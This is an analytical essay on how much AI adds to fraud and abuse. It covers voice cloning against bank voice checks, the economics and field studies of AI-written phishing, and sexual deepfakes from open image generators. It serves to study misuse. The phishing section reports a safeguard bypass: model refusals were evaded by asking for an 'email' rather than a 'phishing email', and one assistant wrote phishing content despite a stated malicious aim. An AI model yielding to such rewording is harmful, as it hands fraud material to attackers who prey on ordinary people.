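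The public evidence for the relative claim comes mostly from the banks. HSBC UK (2020) announced that its system had kept almost £400 million from telephone fraudsters in 2019 alone. But the same announcement put the total since the 2016 launch at just over £395 million, even though more than 40 percent of the fraudulent calls the system had identified came before 2019. HSBC said the system also compares callers with a library of known fraudsters' voices. That would catch a repeat offender who speaks naturally, but presumably not one who plays a copy of the customer's voice.

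The banks' statements that they have seen no such fraud deserve some weight, since they investigate thefts from their own accounts. But a call made with a successful clone leaves much the same record as a genuine customer's call. The call may also be only the first step in a theft. Vahl reported that a woman trusted a caller claiming to be from her bank because he knew about her transactions. If a thief used a clone to learn such details and then used them to deceive the customer by phone, the bank might record the loss as an ordinary impersonation scam.

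### OpenAI withholds Voice Engine

OpenAI developed its own cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. At first it used the model only for preset voices based on professional actors, in ChatGPT from September 2023 and in a service for software developers from November. In March 2024 it revealed that the model could also copy a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI wrote in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it was choosing "to preview but not widely release this technology at this time", partly because of the potential for misuse and the elections that year. The New Hampshire robocall in President Biden's voice had gone out two months before this announcement.

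A small group of partners could use Voice Engine if they obtained the original speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. Withholding it from others also limited beneficial uses, such as helping people who have lost their voices. Doctors used the model and a video made for a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor.

OpenAI's June follow-up, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), explained that the model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into the sounds the sampled speaker would probably make when reading the text. It also said that GPT-4o, OpenAI's new model with built-in speech, would be limited to preset voices on general release.

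OpenAI has since loosened its policy gradually. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices but still limited them to eligible customers. By October 2026, OpenAI let eligible customers copy a person's voice only if that person recorded a set consent statement and the voice in the sample matched that recording.

The public had access to voice cloning despite OpenAI's restraint. ElevenLabs' free service, which Vice's reporter used, had already been available for more than a year. It had few safeguards at launch, and users of the forum 4chan quickly used it to read racist and transphobic text in celebrities' voices. In March 2025 the product-testing organization Consumer Reports published a review of six cloning products. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical safeguard to ensure that the speaker had agreed and relied on the user's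 word. The other two, Resemble AI and Descript, which had bought Lyrebird in 2019, made misuse harder.

A wide release of OpenAI's Voice Engine might have added little risk beyond that of the voice-cloning tools already on the market, though it could have added a good deal compared with a world without cloning. OpenAI could have justified a release by comparing Voice Engine with existing tools, as some developers' safety frameworks allow, but it didn't.

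OpenAI also urged others to prepare, and banks in particular to phase out voice authentication. The response was mixed. In May 2024, Bank of Ireland announced that it would add voice checks as part of an upgrade costing more than €34 million, partly to improve fraud protection (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint checks and warned of a coming fraud crisis (American Banker, *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*).

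Amazon scheduled the voice-checking service it sold to call centers to end on May 20, 2026. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* blamed the decision on Amazon's poor understanding of the field and too little investment, so the closure doesn't necessarily mean the technology failed. Three months after the end date, Microsoft announced a voice check for its own call-center software, with one-time passwords as an optional addition (*Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security*, 2026).

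### The company frauds

The kind of call Schneier had described came within about two years. Hollingsworth's *How robot voice impersonators are coming for your bank accounts* describes a 2019 case in which the chief executive of a British energy company received an urgent call from a man he took to be his boss in Germany, and sent $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The thieves then moved the money to Mexico. *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, covers a later case in which a caller asked a manager for money to complete a corporate acquisition. Emails naming an authorized lawyer supported the request, and the manager paid. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates concluded that the criminals had used a cloned voice.

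The best-known case involved video as well as voice. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, and made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings.

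The case gives unusually clear evidence of marginal risk. Criminals could have sent the written message at any time in the previous 20 years, and it made the employee suspicious. The fake meeting removed that suspicion. But if the police were right about the footage, the meeting was not the live forgery that Schneier had in mind. The criminals avoided the hardest part of real-time impersonation by giving the employee little chance to ask questions.

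These cases show that the method works, but they don't show that it is common, and surveys are no better guide. In research for Starling Bank, which ICAEW cites, 28 percent of British adults, which would be about 15 million people, thought a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the year to August 2024. Many of them probably received an ordinary scam call and guessed that the voice was artificial.

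### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted complaints that referred to AI in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2 percent of the year's roughly one million complaints and 4.3 percent of its $20.9 billion in losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that type |
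|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

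Investment fraud accounts for about 71 percent of the money lost. According to the FBI, criminals use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations with potential investors and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to endorse a scheme. Victims of these videos usually don't know the person shown personally, and may never hear a cloned voice by phone.

The most publicized scam is the call from a relative in distress, in which a parent hears what sounds like their child begging for bail money. Reported losses from such calls, which the FBI counts among romance and confidence scams, came to just over $5 million, less than 1 percent of the AI total. Frauds like the one against the energy company fall under business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. This type of fraud cost victims more than $3 billion in 2025,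 but only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about it mentioned AI. Losses in those 135 cases averaged about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all business email compromise.

All these figures depend on a loose definition. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported refers to artificial intelligence. The label doesn't establish that the criminal used AI, or whether the AI produced a voice, a video or a chat message. A complaint about a fake fund that promises its AI can beat the stock market would qualify even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. The label also doesn't show that the crime would have failed without AI, which we would need to know to judge marginal risk.

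The count also misses victims who did not recognize that AI was used or never complained to the FBI. The FBI argues that many victims of investment fraud did not recognize it, because complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in reported investment fraud losses. That gap does not prove the FBI's point, because it would be the same if most investment fraudsters used no AI. The FBI also notes that the cryptocurrency versions of these scams rely largely on trafficked workers in Southeast Asia.

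Even if the true losses from distress calls were 20 times the reported figure, they would be about $100 million, or half a percent of all losses reported in 2025. But money is a poor measure of some of these harms. Extortion produced the second-most AI-related complaints, after investment fraud, though it accounted for very little of the loss. In employment fraud, the FBI describes applicants who seem to disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to get into a company's private network rather than to steal money directly.

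The figures cannot show a trend either, because the center has no AI count for earlier years. Total reported losses rose by 26 percent in 2025, but this is weak evidence that AI contributed, because they grew faster in 2021 and 2022, by about 64 and 49 percent, before free cloning services attracted wide attention.

### Scoring the judgments

| Judgment | Direction | Size and form of the harm | Verdict |
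|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrebird, 2017: public release would remove the risks | Wrong; cloning became widely known and fraud continued | Fraud, as Lyrebird itself had feared | Wrong when made |
| Schneier, 2017: live telephone forgery would be the larger risk | Right that voices would become unsafe as proof of identity | No size predicted; investment fraud dominates reported losses | Direction held up; ranking undecided |
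| Jia and colleagues, 2018: the system's voices "can easily be distinguished from real voices" | Right for their system in a favorable software test | Later copies passed bank checks | Overtaken |
| Banks, from 2016: a voice is unique and therefore secure | Wrong; a twin passed without software | No large losses publicly traced to voice checks | Wrong when made |
| Banks, from 2017: voice checks are safer than PINs and passwords | Plausible | Banks hold most of the evidence | Undecided |
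| OpenAI, 2024: cloning was too risky for wide release | Right about the risk of impersonation | Effect of withholding one model unknown | Direction held up; benefit undecided |
| Altman, 2025: voiceprints defeated, fraud crisis coming | Right that clones can pass | No sign yet of a crisis caused by voice checks | Undecided |

Schneier's prediction is the hardest of these to score. It closely matches the company frauds, and a ranking by reported losses may understate its accuracy, since a convincing live forgery is the kind of fraud that victims are least likely to recognize as AI. But on the evidence so far, complaints involving recorded endorsements or written conversations report far larger losses than those involving calls from a familiar voice.

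The verdict on Lyrebird applies only to its promise that release would leave "no such risks", not to its openness about the dangers. Public awareness has probably protected some people, though nobody has measured how many. The promise failed because it relied on awareness protecting everyone, and awareness could not protect the banks' voice-recognition systems that Sotelo was already discussing with the BBC.

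## Phishing and the falling cost of targeted fraud

A phishing email poses as a message from a person or company the recipient trusts, in order to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Criminals sent such emails in huge numbers long before language models existed, and email services built filters against them. This history supports the reassuring argument that filters should stop AI-written phishing as readily as human-written phishing, because a filter works the same way whoever wrote the message.

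Kapoor and colleagues used this argument in their 2024 method for judging marginal risk, writing that filters detect spear phishing "whether human or AI-generated". They gave it only as a passing example, and one of the three references they cited for it dated from 2007. They also listed the cost of running models among the uncertainties. For phishing, that cost may matter more than the quality of the writing, because it determines whom a criminal can afford to attack.

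### When an attempt pays

An attempt at fraud is worth making when its chance of success, p, times the sum gained, G, exceeds its cost, C:

p × G > C

If 1 percent of phishing attempts succeed, an attacker who spends $10 in labor on each attempt must get $1,000 from each victim to break even. Cutting the cost to 5 cents lowers that amount to $5, which makes many more people worth attacking even if the emails are no more convincing.

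In this formula, a filter lowers the chance of success. If it blocks nine of every ten emails, the chance drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The $10 attempt then needs a victim worth $10,000, and the 5-cent attempt needs one worth $50. The filter blocks the same share of both attackers' emails, but people with a few hundred dollars to lose are safe only from the first attacker, because much of their protection had come from the attacker's labor costs.

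Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, made a similar point about targeting. Attackers who tailor each message by hand concentrate on the few people with the most money or power, but with a language model they can tailor messages to a much wider group.

The formula also implies that cheap writing makes little difference to the largest frauds. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost its victim roughly $120,000. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a criminal can profitably spend up to $1,200 on each attempt, which is enough to pay a person to write the emails carefully.

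### The cost of answering replies

Sending a scam email takes almost no effort, but in many frauds someone then has to correspond at length with everyone who replies, and most of them never pay. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that a ridiculous story helps the scammer by discouraging people who would reply, grow suspicious and back out. The scammer's time then goes to the most gullible. In one online collection of scam emails, 51 percent claimed that the money came from Nigeria and 34 percent named another West African country, although by then the story was widely known as a scam.

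If a share r of recipients reply, a share s of those repliers eventually pay, each conversation costs h and each email costs c, the profit per email is:

r × (s × G − h) − c

Suppose a scammer sends 100,000 emails at negligible cost and takes $2,000 from each victim. A plausible story gets more replies than an absurd one, but few of the extra people who reply send money.

| Opening story | Replies | Victims | Money taken | Profit at $30 per conversation | Profit at $1 per conversation |
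|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | $20,000 | −$10,000 | $19,000 |
| Absurd | 100 | 8 | $16,000 | $13,000 | $15,900 |

Fraudsters lose money on the plausible story when people handle the conversations, but if software handles them for $1 each, that story becomes the better choice and they rob two more people.

Herley's full model suggests the effect could be much larger when victims are rare. A scammer ranks people by how likely they seem to pay and works down the list. The best stopping point depends on (1 − d)/d × C/G, where d is the share of people who would eventually pay, C is the cost of a conversation and G is the gain after costs. In one of Herley's examples, d falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million, and the number of victims the scammer can profitably find falls by a factor of about 1,000. When d is this small, making conversations ten times cheaper moves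 the stopping point as far as a tenfold rise in d. In that example, the cheaper conversations would let the scammer reach roughly 100 times as many of the existing victims.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied this reasoning to language models in *LLMs and Phishing* (2023). They argued that the labor of persuading people who had already replied had limited scams, and that a scammer with a laptop could now run "hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel". In their view, students who tested whether ChatGPT wrote better phishing emails were missing this risk, which they considered the real one.

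### What the email experiments found

Hazell had GPT-4 write a program to collect the Wikipedia page of every British member of Parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned the pages into short biographies, which OpenAI's models used to write personalized emails to more than 600 members. Hazell sent none of the emails, so the study showed that personalizing them was cheap but did not test whether it worked.

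*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested phishing emails on 112 people. Between 30 and 44 percent clicked on links in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19 to 28 percent for ordinary phishing emails. When people wrote the emails using an established set of rules for deception, 69 to 79 percent clicked.

A year later, the gap between AI and expert phishing emails seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, including Schneier, recruited 101 people around universities for *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026) and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person in the AI groups and compiled a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the email. The fully automated emails drew clicks from 54 percent of recipients, the same as the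 experts' email, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Letting a person correct the AI's work raised the rate only to 56 percent.

With about 25 people in each group, those rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. The expert baseline was also weaker than it sounds. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which first reported the results in 2024, explains that everyone in the expert group received the same email, an invitation to apply for research assistant positions. The AI therefore matched a well-designed mass email to students, rather than emails written by an expert who had studied each target.

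*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the stricter comparison, made on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The software searched the web for each email address, read the first five results and used small models on the researchers' own hardware to write a profile and an email. For 100 other employees, a senior researcher did the same job by hand, with five minutes per person for research and two for writing. The AI's emails drew clicks from 10.0 percent of recipients and the researcher's from 24.2 percent. Generic emails drew clicks from about 4 percent, whether a person or a model had written them.

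| Study | Participants | Ordinary phishing | AI-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rates at TU Braunschweig are lower partly because the university trains its staff against phishing and had warned them that a test was coming. The models tested there were also weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side trial.

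Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalization nearly tripled the click rate, but their design exaggerates the gain. Most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online, while everyone who got a personalized one did. Among 600 people who had public information but got generic emails, click rates ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 percent across subgroups. Compared with that group, personalization came closer to doubling the rate than tripling it. Among recipients of personalized emails, those with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3 percent of the time, about half as often as the others, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails.

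Developers' safeguards did little to prevent this. Heiding and colleagues got past most models' refusals by asking for an "email" instead of a "phishing email". *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that Meta AI wrote phishing content even though the request stated its malicious purpose. Czybik and colleagues used open-weight models, so the developers would not have seen their requests.

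### What an email costs, and what a conversation costs

An AI-written phishing email has cost a few cents or less since 2023. Hazell put the cost at 1 cent using Anthropic's Claude, Heiding and colleagues at about 4 cents in 2024, and Czybik and colleagues at just under 3 cents in 2026. The later figures cover more work than Hazell's, since they include searching the web and compiling a profile as well as writing the email.

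The large fall in cost came from replacing human labor. When Heiding and colleagues did the research and writing by hand for four targets, each target took about 34 minutes, or about $20 of work at average US wages and $3 at average Russian ones. At the same wages, the seven-minute emails at TU Braunschweig would cost about $4 or 64 cents each. Those emails had a higher click rate than the AI's, but each click would still cost between about $2.60 and $17, compared with 30 cents for the AI's.

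AI-written spear phishing costs more per click than ordinary spam. Heiding and colleagues estimated that sending an email costs about 1 cent, because filters block overused domains and attackers must keep buying new ones. At the university's click rates, generic email would cost about 25 cents per click and AI-personalized email about 40 cents. Personalization is useful to an attacker who has a limited list of targets, such as the staff of one hospital, and wants as many of them as possible to click.

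Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Their model assumes that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to one. They took the 2.35 percent rate from legitimate online marketing because no credible estimate existed for fraud. On these assumptions, an attacker with Russian labor costs who spent $16,120 building the software would break even after about 10,000 targets. If 10 percent of targets clicked, as at TU Braunschweig, rather than 54 percent, the break-even point would rise to about 90,000. The model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably overstates profits.

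Conversations are more expensive to automate than emails. At a security conference in August 2026, a researcher described using AI personas to follow more than 1,000 scam conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average, according to SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks*. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, most of them trafficking survivors who had worked in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust through scripted chat. Insiders said that cost was the main barrier to automating this work, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. A further fall in model prices would therefore affect these scams more than emails, which already cost only 3 cents each.

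The technology may be ready for targeted fraud. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46 percent) complied with the AI and four (18 percent) with the human. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app, so the result shows that an AI can persuade people to comply, but not that it does so better than a professional scammer.

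Herley suggested exploiting the same cost by flooding scammers with false victims who waste their time. Language models make this practical. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps up long conversations with scammers to study them. But wasting scammers' time works only while that time is expensive, and the falling price of language models that makes false victims cheap will also make it cheaper for scammers to talk to them.

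### Why so few victims mention AI

If the cost model is right, tailored fraud should be spreading to people who were once not worth the effort of targeting, but the field data are too crude to show whether this is happening. Czybik and colleagues cite a security company's finding that spear phishing makes up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. A steady rise in spear phishing's share of emails would be good evidence for the model, but they give no figures for other years. Hazell cites another company, Darktrace, which saw novel social engineering attacks increase by 135 percent between January and February 2023 and attributed the increase to chatbots, mainly because of the timing. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT existed for only about the last year of that period.

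Only about half a percent of the complaints to the FBI about business email compromise mentioned AI, but this low count may not contradict the model. These are high-value frauds, in which saving effort on writing should matter least, and victims can rarely tell whether AI wrote an email. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Hidden use alone could therefore explain the low count.

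Effective filters are a less convincing explanation, because they stop recycled messages, but a model can write a new one for every target. When Heiding and colleagues tried to use real spam for their control group, many email programs blocked it, often because people had already reported its text or links, and the researchers had to soften the message until it got through. At TU Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. The researchers there had put their server on the filter's list of approved senders for the trial itself, so the click rates don't reflect any filtering. They noted that once someone had spotted the campaign, a filter could have caught it by its repeated sender names.

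Better phishing filters may be possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent, which would make the filter unusable.

Hidden use explains why victims rarely mention AI, but not why reported losses show no obvious jump even though chatbots are widely used. The most likely reason is that the hardest part of many frauds comes after the writing. Herley noted that criminals can steal passwords by the millions, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage "mules", people who move the stolen money. If a gang has only enough mules to empty 50 accounts a month, a thousand more stolen passwords will not bring in much more money. In the romance scams, workers hand each victim over to senior specialists for the final stage,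 which insiders considered too important to leave to software.

Evidence from TU Braunschweig suggests that the claim that filters already deal with spear phishing does not hold for personalized email. It is unclear whether AI adds much to the harm from phishing, because nobody has good figures for how often a click leads to a loss, or for how many people of modest means now receive tailored attacks. Schneier and Raghavan correctly identified which part of a scam was labor-intensive, and scammers have adopted language models as they expected. But they wrote in 2023 that one scammer could already run thousands of conversations at once, and two years later Gressel and colleagues had found no operation that had automated the whole scam.

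## Image generators and sexual images of real people

Non-consensual intimate imagery is the policy term for sexual images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A fake image of this kind does harm as soon as other people see it. There is no later step at which most attempts fail, as there is with phishing, where an email earns nothing until someone clicks on it and someone else moves the money.

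People faked sexual images of real people long before AI could generate them. Anyone skilled with Photoshop could put one person's face on another's body. From 2017, face-swapping software and "nudify" tools, which make a clothed person in a photo appear naked, became easier to find. By 2020, one bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Kapoor and colleagues count this as part of the existing risk. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew cite an estimate that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them featuring women.

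*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of the older tools. Photoshop took time and practice, and early AI generators often produced pictures that were easy to recognize as fake. Few tools could place a chosen person in any scene a user described.

### The argument from Photoshop

In August 2022, the London company Stability AI released the weights of an image generator called Stable Diffusion. Within weeks, users had made demeaning pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, responded that people who misuse technology "from Stable Diffusion to Photoshop" should be ashamed, according to *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, a Washington Post story from September 2022. He treated both as ordinary tools and blamed their users, which came close to saying that an image generator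 adds little because photo editors could already fake sexual images.

Mostaque had also told the columnist Parmy Olson that a rise in fake images was inevitable, and that people would get used to it and assume a suspicious picture was "probably just created". Olson replied in the Taipei Times (2022) that Photoshop might still make a better fake of a politician, but that Stable Diffusion was free and needed much less skill, because anyone could keep pressing a button until it produced something convincing.

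OpenAI had already accepted this point about its own generator, DALL-E 2. In *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter summary of the company's risk assessment, Fawzi reported that the model made altering a photo much easier and faster than in Photoshop. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the same change as a benefit, telling KQED that "not everyone has the skills to do Photoshop." But a tool that doesn't require those skills also makes it easier for someone to humiliate an ex-girlfriend.

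Mostaque's expectation that people would stop believing pictures resembles Lyrebird's argument about voices, and it fits sexual images even less well. A fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even among classmates who all know it is fake, whereas a fake news photo fails if nobody believes it.

Anyone arguing that generators added little would have had a stronger case comparing them with the Telegram bot than with Photoshop. Casper and colleagues wrote that older methods, including nudify apps, all required a lot of material about the victim, or time, or skill. That claim is hard to reconcile with a bot that had made 100,000 images. Generators therefore added less for someone who knew about such bots than for someone who would otherwise have used Photoshop. Their main advantages over the bots were more realistic images and a wider range of scenes.

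### Two release decisions in 2022

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model. Like Stable Diffusion, it was a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing noise added to its training images. OpenAI removed sexual and violent images from the training data, explaining that the model would otherwise learn to produce explicit pictures on request. The removal also made the model produce fewer pictures of women, so OpenAI had to rebalance the data.

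OpenAI's published risk assessment had six headings: explicit content, bias, harassment and exploitation, disinformation, economic effects, and copyright. It called the potential for targeted harassment, bullying and exploitation a "principal area of concern".

About 25 outside researchers had tested the model for OpenAI, starting in February. They recommended that it not generate realistic faces or let users upload them. OpenAI declined, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that removing the feature would prevent the company from learning how to offer it safely. OpenAI told early users not to post realistic faces on social media, then dropped that rule in June. In September it allowed people to upload and edit photos with realistic faces, and opened the service to everyone.

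Early figures for DALL·E 2 looked reassuring, but they left out any violations that OpenAI's system missed. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images by May 18. According to The Decoder, the system had flagged 0.05 percent of them, or about 1,500, as possible violations. In September, the Post's reporter uploaded and edited pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, although OpenAI's rules restricted images of public figures.

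Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on August 22. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, named no particular harm. It described a license that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user". That wording covers users who do not want to see nudity, but not the people whose bodies the images imitate. Users could also adjust or remove the filter.

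| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hosted, with a waiting list until September 2022 | Weights free to download |
| Sexual images in the training data | Filtered out | Included in the first versions |
| Controls on use | Filters on requests and pictures; suspension of users | License terms and a removable filter |
| Harms named at release | Six categories | None in particular |
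| Main concern | Harassment, bullying and exploitation among the principal ones | A few companies controlling AI, according to Mostaque |

Mostaque expected 99 percent of users to have good intentions. Sifted reported that when critics raised pornography and deepfakes, he replied that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird". Even if his estimate was right, it is a poor measure of the harm. If a tool has 10 million users, 1 percent is 100,000 people, and each can make many images of many victims.

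Stability AI also had a warning before the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated August 17, records that 4chan users obtained a leaked copy and made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Canceling the release would not have undone the leak, but releasing the model officially made it much easier to find and gave other developers a common base for their own tools.

Casper and colleagues also blamed OpenAI. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration for Stable Diffusion, and Casper and colleagues complained that OpenAI's assessment hardly discussed imitators. OpenAI did warn in the assessment that showing what the technology could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar systems, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. So OpenAI foresaw the problem, but its restrictions applied only to its own model.

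In November, Stability AI released a second version, which it had trained after removing sexual images from the data. This version also made celebrities harder to imitate, according to Fortune (2022). The change did not affect copies of the first version, which had come out three months earlier. Researchers interviewed for Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* later said that people making AI-generated child sexual abuse material mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the earlier series.

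### From celebrities to anyone with a few photos

At first, people mainly misused Stable Diffusion to fake images of celebrities. That changed once users could adapt the model to one person. DreamBooth, a method released in September 2022, could teach a model someone's appearance from only three to five pictures. Pictures from a social media account or a school yearbook were enough, so people who had never been in the news could become targets.

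A model also had to be adapted to a particular woman only once. After someone shared the adapted version, others could make new pictures of her without training a model themselves. Developers then built simple apps and websites on top of the open models, so customers with no technical knowledge could get a result in minutes. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many prominent open models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, where no company checks the requests.

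As with phishing, the drop in effort changed who was worth targeting. Few people would spend several evenings learning Photoshop to humiliate a classmate, but many more might do it if making the image took only five minutes.

Much of the sharing took place on Civitai, a website for adapted image models. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) studied more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from the site. Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, argued in late 2023 that people with bad intentions were "such a small portion" of its users. The site had 10 million unique visitors a month, according to Goldman's *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. Maier also defended sexual content on technical grounds, saying models that learn anatomy badly also draw worse fingers.

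Mainly because of these changes, Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that open image models posed "considerable marginal risk". They had compared the models with older tools and with hosted generators, whose developers could enforce safeguards. They also considered it infeasible to stop the spread of models that ordinary people already had on their laptops.

They were more hopeful about limiting distribution. Websites could remove models adapted to make sexual images of real people, and social networks could remove the images. Stop NCII, a nonprofit service, already coordinated takedowns across platforms. But they warned that abusers could move to smaller, anonymous or encrypted services, which might also weaken any new laws.

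### Measuring the growth

Kamachee and colleagues collected several counts of what happened after 2022. They all rise steeply, but they measure different things:

- The security company ActiveFence found that online discussions about making sexual images of private individuals increased by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023.
- Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 providers of such images attracted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Links advertising these services on social platforms had increased by more than 2,000 percent since the start of that year.
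- The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.
- The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and removes child abuse imagery, reported a 26,362 percent rise in the photorealistic AI videos it discovered between 2024 and 2025.

The ActiveFence figure is the most direct evidence that abuse spread beyond celebrities, although it is a count of conversations rather than pictures. Graphika counted visitors, some of whom may have left without making anything. The American center's total includes reports about nudify apps and AI-written guides to grooming children, as well as images. Reports can also increase because companies look harder for offenses.

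The video figure is less informative than its size suggests, because an increase from 10 videos to about 2,650 would produce the same percentage. It shows that a rare type of material became common enough for investigators to find regularly, but not how much exists. The danger is still real. The foundation said the videos often included real and recognizable children, and in early 2025 police made dozens of arrests connected to an online group devoted to AI-generated abuse material.

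These counts also don't distinguish added harm from fakes that people would otherwise have made with Photoshop, which raise the AI total without adding victims. Such substitution is unlikely to explain most of the growth, though, because the new services attracted customers who could not have made a convincing fake themselves.

The best evidence on the marginal risk of open release comes from comparing DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which had similar abilities and appeared less than five months apart in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of specific people. Casper and colleagues found Reddit users who had tried and failed to get pornography from it with indirect wording, often losing their accounts. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion, however, became standard tools for making abusive sexual images of real people.

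DALL-E 2's record would probably have been worse if Stable Diffusion had not existed, because abusers had little reason to keep attacking DALL-E 2's filters once they could download a model without any. Researchers did later get some sexual content past those filters. Even so, DALL-E 2's record is unlikely to have been as bad as Stable Diffusion's, because OpenAI could suspend accounts and repair its filters, while Stability AI could do neither for downloaded copies.

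Video generators have since followed much the same path. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open-weight video models by counting search results. On Civitai and a site that archives its content, one family accounted for 62 percent of the results for sexual models and 41 percent of the results for other models. The researchers used sexual content in general as a proxy for content made without consent, so these figures show which models people prefer for sexual content, not the number of victims.

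### Grok, and what the law could reach

Hosting a model may not solve the problem, despite the contrast between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. In July 2022, a user had already reported finding child sexual abuse images in the public feed of Midjourney, another hosted generator. Midjourney removed them, and its chief executive said that such incidents were relatively few given its millions of users.

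A much larger controversy arose in the winter of 2025 to 2026 over Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), the UK threatened to ban both Grok and Musk's social network, X, for letting users create explicit fake images of real people, including children. Musk's companies controlled both the model and the network, so they could restrict requests and remove pictures. People still made the images, which shows that hosting a model helps prevent abuse only if the company uses that control.

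Governments can at least put pressure on a company that hosts an image generator. Britain could press xAI to change Grok, or could block access to it, but banning a company cannot remove Stable Diffusion from people's laptops.

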